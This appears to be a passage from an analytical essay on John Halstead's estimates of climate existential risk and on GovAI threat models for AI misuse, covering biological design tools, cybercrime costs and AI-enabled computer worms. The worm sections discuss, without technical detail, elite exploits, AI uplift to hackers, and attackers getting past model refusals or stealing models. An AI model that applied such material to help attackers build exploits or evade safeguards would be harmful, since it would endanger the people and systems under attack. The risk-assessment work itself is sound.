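- Conflict between them accounts for 10% of the AI risk that comes from great-power war, 30% of the biological risk and 20% of the risk from other human activities.

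On the first two inputs, climate change accounts for about 7% of the risk of an India–Pakistan war. Multiplying this by the shares in the third input gives between 0.7% and 2% of the existential risk from great-power war. If India and China added nothing, great-power war would have to create between 5 and 15 percentage points of existential risk for climate's part to reach 1 in 1,000. That is a very bleak assumption, so the upper figure of 1 in 1,000 leaves a generous margin on these inputs.

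Because the inputs multiply, doubling any one of them doubles that part of the result. Leaving out the United States matters more, because Halstead believes that nearly all the AI risk from great-power war comes from US rivalry with China. If that rivalry adds two percentage points to existential risk this century, and climate change is responsible for 1% of it, the result is 1 in 5,000, twenty times his best guess. A 1% influence would be almost impossible to detect in the history of wars.

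Halstead acknowledges that there is "essentially no literature" on many of these inputs. He defends putting numbers on them because people who refuse to still have opinions about which risks are larger, and a model at least lets people see where they disagree. The hundredfold gap between his two estimates gives a more accurate picture of what he knows than either figure alone.

### Comparison with AI, pathogens and nuclear war

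The report is meant to help someone who wants to do the most good with their time and money, given what everyone else is already doing. Halstead ranks advanced AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war above climate change on the margin, meaning that an extra pound or hour would do more good there. He puts current climate spending at about $10 billion a year from philanthropists and $1 trillion from society as a whole.

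He does not want any of that money moved. He says he would like governments and businesses to spend more on climate, and mentions that he helped set up the Climate Change Fund. He complains that other catastrophic risks do not get comparable attention.

To show how neglected the other risks are, Halstead asks readers to imagine a world that spent only a million dollars on climate, and says the other risks are in an even worse position. A reader objected that governments spend billions on defence against biological attack and a great deal on nuclear threats, and that two large funders were giving hundreds of millions a year to reduce catastrophic risks. Halstead agreed and promised to amend the passage, but the version on the book's website still contains it. The other risks can still be more neglected than climate, but by much less than his comparison implies.

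He cites a 2017 survey of hundreds of leading AI researchers whose median answers implied about a 4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is 4,000 times his best guess for the indirect risk from climate change and 40 times his upper figure.

These ratios compare very different kinds of estimate. The 4% is a summary of what AI researchers believed, without any description of the steps that would lead to extinction. The climate figures come from one author's model, which counts only the routes he included and multiplies several small numbers together. The climate figures also cover outcomes that the AI figure leaves out, because existential catastrophe is broader than extinction.

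A survey of climate scientists might well produce a higher number than Halstead's model, since one researcher gave him the 10% figure for a moist or runaway greenhouse. A step-by-step model of AI risk might likewise produce less than 4%. It would be fairer to ask the same people the same questions about both risks. Good Judgment's Superforecasters, a group of experienced forecasters, considered climate change as a possible cause of extinction in a separate study listed in What We Owe the Future's *Supplementary Materials*.

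AI would still rank above climate if the ratio were far below 4,000. If the indirect risk from climate were 1 in 5,000, it would be 200 times smaller than the survey's figure for AI. The case for ranking nuclear war above climate is weaker. Ord, whose estimates Halstead uses in the chapter on war, gives nuclear war a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century, the same as Halstead's upper figure for climate. If we accept that upper figure, the reason for ranking nuclear war higher would have to be its neglect or the number of people it could kill without ending civilisation.

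Halstead also claims that his ranking holds for people who care only about those alive today. He cites forecasts of an 8% chance of thermonuclear war by 2070 and a 7% chance that synthetic biology will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. These are strong reasons for concern on any view. But his existential risk figures cannot settle the ranking for someone who cares only about the present generation. That person should compare expected deaths and suffering, including the millions of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution that Halstead mentions.

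### Objections and later changes

The most persistent criticism in the online discussion of the report was that Halstead treats dangers one at a time and ignores systemic and cascading risks, in which food shortages, migration, financial trouble and weak governments make one another worse. Critics also said he had missed much of the research on climate and global catastrophe, and asked whether anyone had reviewed his overall method. He replied that many people had read the whole report and were free to criticise any of it.

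Halstead maintained that he had analysed cascading risk by tracing a path from climate change to civil conflict to war, and asked which other paths he had missed. He also argued that badly priced water, immigration restrictions and the war on drugs do about as much harm as climate change. He said that if climate change added between 0.01 and 1 percentage points to existential risk through cascades, so would all of these, and doom would be almost certain.

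This shows that critics need to estimate the size of a cascade as well as describe one. But the argument only works near the top of his range. A hundred problems that each added 0.01 percentage points would create a total risk of about 1%, far from certain doom, and even 0.01 points (1 in 10,000) is ten times his best guess for the indirect risk. A chain with one path also leaves out the critics' main idea, that several moderate shocks arriving together may do more damage than their separate effects would suggest.

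*Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper by Luke Kemp and colleagues, called for much more research on warming of 3°C or more, including the possibility of societal collapse and extinction, according to Longterm Wiki's summary. Halstead could accept most of this, since he also complains that worst-case emissions have received too little study. A low estimate of the risk, if based on thin evidence, can be a good reason to fund research, even for someone who would not spend the next pound on cutting emissions. Kemp's chapter *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* describes early findings that one ecosystem's collapse can trigger another's. It also reports the IPCC's narrower range for climate sensitivity, evidence that Halstead uses too.

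Critics of MacAskill's book raised a similar problem. Schliesser (2022), in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1*, quotes MacAskill's admission that nobody knows what a world more than 7°C warmer would be like. MacAskill then says it is hard to see how even 7 to 10°C of warming could lead directly to the collapse of civilisation. Being unable to think of a route is weak evidence that none exists when most research stops below 5°C. Halstead does better by examining crops and heat stress at higher temperatures, but he too has few studies to work with.

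Émile Torres argued more broadly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that longtermist writing, including Halstead's, leaves readers with "a rosy picture of the climate crisis". One reader replied by quoting Halstead's statement that climate change is one of the most important problems in the world. Torres's charge does not fit the report, in which Halstead expects severe harm to the poorest countries and calls preventing it a clear moral responsibility.

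Some of the report's premises are out of date. Halstead cited the Inflation Reduction Act, passed while he was writing, as a sign that climate policy would strengthen, but in July 2025 Congress cut back many of its tax credits for clean energy. This weakens his case for expecting 2 to 2.5°C of warming more than it weakens his estimate of 2.7°C, which did not assume stronger policy. It has little effect on the extinction models, because abandoning subsidies in one country would not bring the world close to burning three trillion tonnes of carbon.

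A higher chance of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation would matter more for the war model, because a collapse would weaken the monsoon and damage farming in India. But in his pessimistic case, Halstead already attributes a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan to climate change. Raising that share to two-thirds would at most double the result, to 1 in 500.

In 2022 he cited forecasts that AI able to transform society would arrive in 2040, and systems better than people at all relevant tasks in 2042. Earlier dates would strengthen his case for working on AI, because they would leave less time to make it safe. They would also make it more important to estimate how explosive growth would affect emissions, an effect his extinction models leave out.

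## Estimating harm from the misuse of AI

When Halstead ranked AI above climate change in 2022, he relied partly on a survey in which researchers gave a probability of extinction without describing how it would happen. At GovAI, he has tried to describe the steps by which misuse of AI could cause harm, first as leader of its Threat Modelling Team and now as Director of Research.

AI companies test new models for dangerous abilities. Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a test of hacking skill, and its predecessor solved 30%. The company can't tell from the scores how much more damage hackers will do, because hackers may already have the skill or may lack something else they need. GovAI uses the term threat model for a structured account of how an AI capability could lead to harm and how large or likely that harm is. A threat model is meant to isolate uplift, the increase in what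 an actor can do, or in the harm done, that is due to access to AI.

Companies need estimates of harm from AI misuse to set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they commit to added safeguards. OpenAI tracks abilities that could cause more than $100 billion of economic damage, while California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, uses a figure of $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* that there is little agreement on which figure is right, and that few published threat models connect a test result to either.

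### Biological tools

Halstead's essay *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from about mid-2024, covers AI systems that researchers develop with biological data to support biological research and engineering. Some of these tools predict protein structures, while others design new proteins or automate experiments. Halstead thinks most of them pose little risk, but he worries that some design tools might help an expert do something nobody has done before. This differs from the usual worry about chatbots, which is that they might help a novice do what experts can already do.

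He gives four reasons why policies made for chatbots fit these tools badly:

- A handful of companies build the leading chatbots, but many research groups in many countries build biological tools, often cheaply. Voluntary agreements would need far more signatories, and developers could move abroad to escape strict rules.
- Companies test a chatbot by trying to get dangerous advice out of it, and experts usually know that advice already. The same test on a design tool could create dangerous new knowledge, and checking the answer could require a hazardous experiment.
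- Biologists have strong norms of openness and let anyone download most of their leading tools. Users can then remove the safeguards easily.
- The computing power that goes into training a chatbot is a good guide to its abilities. Biological tools vary much more, so a rule that covers only the largest models may miss the most dangerous ones.

The point about openness has held up fairly well. Only 3% of 375 biological AI tools in one survey had any safeguards, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the international report of the same name. But some companies, such as Isomorphic Labs, keep their latest models private, according to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026*, which also lists several prominent open tools.

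Halstead's first proposal is that governments regularly review the published literature on biological tools. Officials would list the abilities that worry them, judge how much risk each would create, and look for evidence that existing tools have them, so nobody would need to run a dangerous experiment. *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, by Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, covers the same tools. Halstead credits the Centre, a British think tank, with a similar idea. Such a review would find open tools only after people had downloaded them, and it would miss private ones. Halstead accepts that governments may eventually have to approve the riskiest tools before publication.

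His other proposal is mandatory screening of gene synthesis orders. Some companies that make DNA to order already check for dangerous pathogens, and he wants the law to require all of them to do so. Screening would also help against attackers who don't use AI. Halstead notes that thousands of people can already make viruses from scratch, and that the price of gene synthesis fell by a factor of 1,000 between 2000 and 2016. He thinks design tools may one day produce pathogens unlike any known ones, so screening would have to improve along with the tools.

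His account of the law needs updating. A 2023 American executive order required developers of the largest biological models to report their plans, and Halstead counted three known models above its threshold. The government has since rescinded the order, as Peppin and colleagues (2025) note in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, the current American plan includes synthesis screening, though a plan does not oblige every supplier to screen. In Britain, where Halstead found no rules for biological tools, the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced up to £300 million of government funding and company commitments for work on resilience. This research programme puts no duty on tool developers.

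Halstead wrote that the EU's AI Act did not cover biological tools, but added in an appendix that its definition of a general-purpose model was imprecise. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) address that ambiguity in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*. They argue that developers of ESM3, a large biological model, and similar models should have the same duties to assess and reduce risk as developers of the most powerful general-purpose systems.

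GovAI's list of Halstead's publications includes a second text on biology, *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*. It covers models whose developers already have duties to manage these risks but have wide discretion over how to meet them. Companies use different methods and baselines, so officials can't easily compare their results. Officials also see little of how companies respond to new findings. Companies have mostly tested the versions they release to the public, and have given less attention to trusted access programmes, which give selected users different terms of access. One of the paper's leading recommendations, out of nine, is to evaluate the biological risks of those programmes too.

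In the same appendix, Halstead thought it likely that developers would eventually combine language models with biological tools. The combined models would count as general-purpose, so the AI Act would cover them.

He also expected general-purpose systems to operate separate biological tools for people who could not use them alone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes AI agents that increasingly coordinate several such tools throughout a research project. *Five Things* (2026) reports a small GovAI case study in which an AI engineer with no background in biology adapted a biological model with help from a coding agent.

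These developments blur the distinction between the two kinds of system more than the distinction between the two kinds of risk. If a general-purpose model did the designing itself, a few large companies would probably control access to it and the EU's rules would apply. Policies made for chatbots would then fit better than Halstead feared. His warning about testing would also apply to those companies, because testing what their models can design might itself produce something dangerous. But the open tools remain available to anyone who has the skill to use them, or who has an AI agent with that skill.

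### The cost of cybercrime

Estimates of the annual global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Many of the headline figures come from security firms, which gain publicity from large numbers. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) reviewed 27 estimates and then made their own, so that companies could judge how much additional crime would count as severe harm.

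They counted the money criminals take, the cost of responding to attacks and the cost of preventing them. They included online fraud as well as hacking, partly because fraud is how criminals often make money from stolen data. They left out lost business, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which are harder to measure. Three sources gave them the total:

- An American academic survey of individual victims, scaled up to the world, gave direct losses of about $200 billion a year.
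- A British government survey of businesses, also scaled up, gave losses and response costs of about $200 billion.
- Figures for global spending on cybersecurity added about $100 billion for prevention.

The sum is $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The outline of the same report gives a narrower range of $200 billion to $550 billion. Surveys of victims are a sensible basis because they include crimes that victims don't report to the police. The scaling is the weak step because it extrapolates from two rich countries to the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if losses are proportional to output, an error of $1 billion in the American figure becomes an error of about $4 billion in the worldwide figure.

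The table shows how much cybercrime would have to rise to add a given amount of harm each year.

| Current cost of cybercrime | Rise that adds $1bn | Rise that adds $10bn | Rise that adds $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn (low end) | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| $500bn (central estimate) | 0.2% | 2% | 20% |
| $1tn (high end) | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

At the central estimate of $500 billion, AI would add $100 billion of harm if it increased cybercrime by a fifth. Lukosiute and colleagues think AI could do this by making existing kinds of crime more efficient, without any new kind of attack. At the low end of the interval, cybercrime would have to double to add the same amount. A rise of a fifth is enough at the central estimate only if spending on prevention rises as fast as crime. If that spending stayed the same, the other $400 billion would have to rise by 25%.

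A company needs to know how much AI increases crime as well as the baseline, but Lukosiute and colleagues leave estimating the increase to later research. They also warn that the data on cybercrime are too poor for anyone to observe a rise of this size directly. They suggest watching for AI-written code in malicious software, talk of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the labour that fraud operations employ. AI also helps defenders, so it could even reduce crime overall.

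The $100 billion figure is also difficult to apply because companies' safety policies mostly address single catastrophes, whereas cybercrime consists of many small offences. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that European regulators may still expect companies to count the accumulated harm, because the EU's code of practice lists large-scale cyberattacks as a risk to assess.

### Computer worms

A worm is a malicious program that spreads between computers by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that damage data, because two of them, WannaCry and NotPetya, were plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. They put the cost of WannaCry at about $1 billion and of NotPetya at about $10 billion. Both attacks came in 2017, within two months of a leak of powerful hacking tools from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploits" for tools of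 this class, which target widely used software, give the attacker a high degree of control, and work without any mistake by the victim.

They infer that making such an exploit is the main obstacle to a major worm. Other kinds of cyberattack face many obstacles. In GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, for example, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack on the American power grid would have to be about 10,000 times more disruptive than any grid cyberattack so far.

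Their model sorts possible attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states, and multiplies three quantities:

- Capability is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the class could launch a data-damaging worm within a year.
- Willingness is the chance that at least one member of the class would launch one if able.
- Damages are the economic cost of the attack.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose lone professional hackers have a capability of 1% and a willingness of 80%, so the chance that they attack is 0.8%. A group of states has a capability of 50% and a willingness of 10%, so its chance of attacking is 5%. The chance that neither attacks is 0.992 × 0.95, so the chance of an attack is about 5.8%. If AI raises the hackers' capability to 25%, their chance of attacking rises to 20% and the total chance to 24%. If an attack would cause $30 billion in damage,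 the expected cost rises from $1.7 billion to $7.2 billion. The harm due to AI is the difference, $5.5 billion.

They count only the first major attack in a year, because it might prompt better defences or inspire imitators. They use worst-case studies to set an upper limit of about $150 billion on damages.

In the AI uplift scenario, a study at the end of 2025 finds that frontier AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop elite exploits in three months of full-time work. By default, anyone can download the AI model, and it has no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti made their own estimates and, with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters. Thirteen superforecasters and eight experts took part in the first wave in mid-2025. Thirteen superforecasters but only four experts took part in the second, which ran into January 2026.

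The model gives additional damages of roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. In the first wave, respondents also estimated the risk directly, without the model. The table gives their median answers for 2026, with baseline chances calculated from the reported increases.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm causing at least $10bn of damage, no further AI progress | about 12% | about 5% |
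| The same, with AI uplift | 41% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all data-damaging worms, no further AI progress | $15bn | $10bn |
| The same, with AI uplift | $67bn | $33bn |

Past attacks suggest a much lower baseline for total damage. Two attacks from 2009 to 2025 cost about $11 billion between them, or less than $1 billion a year. Halstead and Righetti call the respondents' baseline implausible and put more weight on their other methods. Small chances of extreme damage can greatly affect such an estimate. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and a one in 1,000 chance of $3 trillion adds $3 billion to the expected total. The totals with AI uplift, given in the report's abstract as "tens of billions of dollars", are equally doubtful. The relative increase of three to five times is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the baseline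 being right.

The model may understate the danger from large groups. Halstead and Righetti think there are between 10,000 and 100,000 lone professional hackers. If a quarter of them are capable and ten are willing, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten is also capable, assuming ability and willingness are unrelated. But with capability at 25%, the formula can never give more than 25% for the whole group. They say that in retrospect it might have been better to include the number of attackers separately.

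The evidence on willingness could push the estimate the other way. Lone hackers launched many worms before 2005, when security was weaker, which shows that plenty of people will cause widespread disruption if they can. But of the fifteen major worms up to 2008 in the dataset Halstead and Righetti use, only two damaged data. Respondents disagreed most about how willing states are and how capable the middle categories of attacker are.

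### Safeguards and later evidence

The survey also covered two alternatives to releasing an unrestricted model to everyone. In one, the company keeps control of the model, trains it to refuse dangerous requests and guards against attempts to get round the refusals. In the other, selected defenders get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else can download it. The median expert and the median superforecaster thought both alternatives would reduce the risk, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

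Many thought refusals would stop amateurs more than states or criminal groups, who might get past them or steal the model. Several doubted that four months was long enough for defenders. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that users install 90% of security updates for widely used software within two weeks to three months of release. On that estimate, four months would be enough for flaws that defenders find and fix in the first few weeks, but too short for many others. In the longer run, developers can use AI to fix software before they sell it, so the danger may be greatest just after a model is released.

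Events since 2020 partly support the idea that elite exploits are the main obstacle. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search a public list of exploits that attackers had used, and found four elite exploits between 2020 and 2024 and five in 2025. All came from states or commercial spyware firms, so lone hackers still seemed to lack the ability. However, those who had such exploits did not launch another worm like NotPetya, which suggests that motive matters at least as much for states. Security systems are also better at detecting programs that spread quickly, so a successful worm would now have to be more complex than those of 2017, and an exploit alone might not be enough.

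AI has come much closer to the scenario since the survey, when frontier models were good at finding software flaws but poor at exploiting them. Early in 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of browser flaws. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed in April, produced 181 on the same flaws. However, none of the exploits Anthropic described had every feature of an elite exploit, and expert teams with large budgets produced them, not the moderately skilled individuals in the scenario. Anthropic also at first gave only about 150 vetted organisations access to Mythos, which is much safer than the access assumed in the damage estimates.

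In the summary of the worm report, the median expert expected AI to reach the scenario's level in 2031 and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. The dates in a later chapter are 2032 and 2030. Halstead and Righetti say these forecasts "now appear conservative". They also say they cannot rule out that an unrestricted model as capable as Mythos would already reach that level.

### Arguments over quantification

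Peppin and colleagues argue that research on AI and biological risk is at an early stage and often speculative. They want researchers to examine the whole chain from an AI model to harm, including materials, skills and laboratories, and to focus on models built for biology. Halstead had also called for more attention to biological models. Their advice to study the whole chain is a useful check on his work on worms, in which he and Righetti focus on one step and rely on a small survey to confirm that the others are easier.

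There is also demand for more of this work. EBRC's *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025) warns that without well-defined threat models, developers cannot tell which tools need restricted access.

Halstead and Righetti accept that numbers can convey too much confidence and that many of theirs rest on fragmentary data. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts. They defend their numbers largely as Halstead defended his climate model, adding that a rough idea of a risk's size can guide a decision. They give wide intervals to discourage readers from taking the figures too literally.

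This defence works well when every plausible answer leads to the same decision. Halstead and Righetti recommend testing whether a model can develop elite exploits, and even $1 billion a year in additional damages would justify paying for those tests. The defence is less helpful in deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. Their estimate of expected harm is far below OpenAI's $100 billion threshold, but their estimate for a worst-case worm is above it, so the answer depends on whether OpenAI counts the average outcome or the worst one. Halstead and Righetti do not settle how much risk is acceptable, leaving that to future work.
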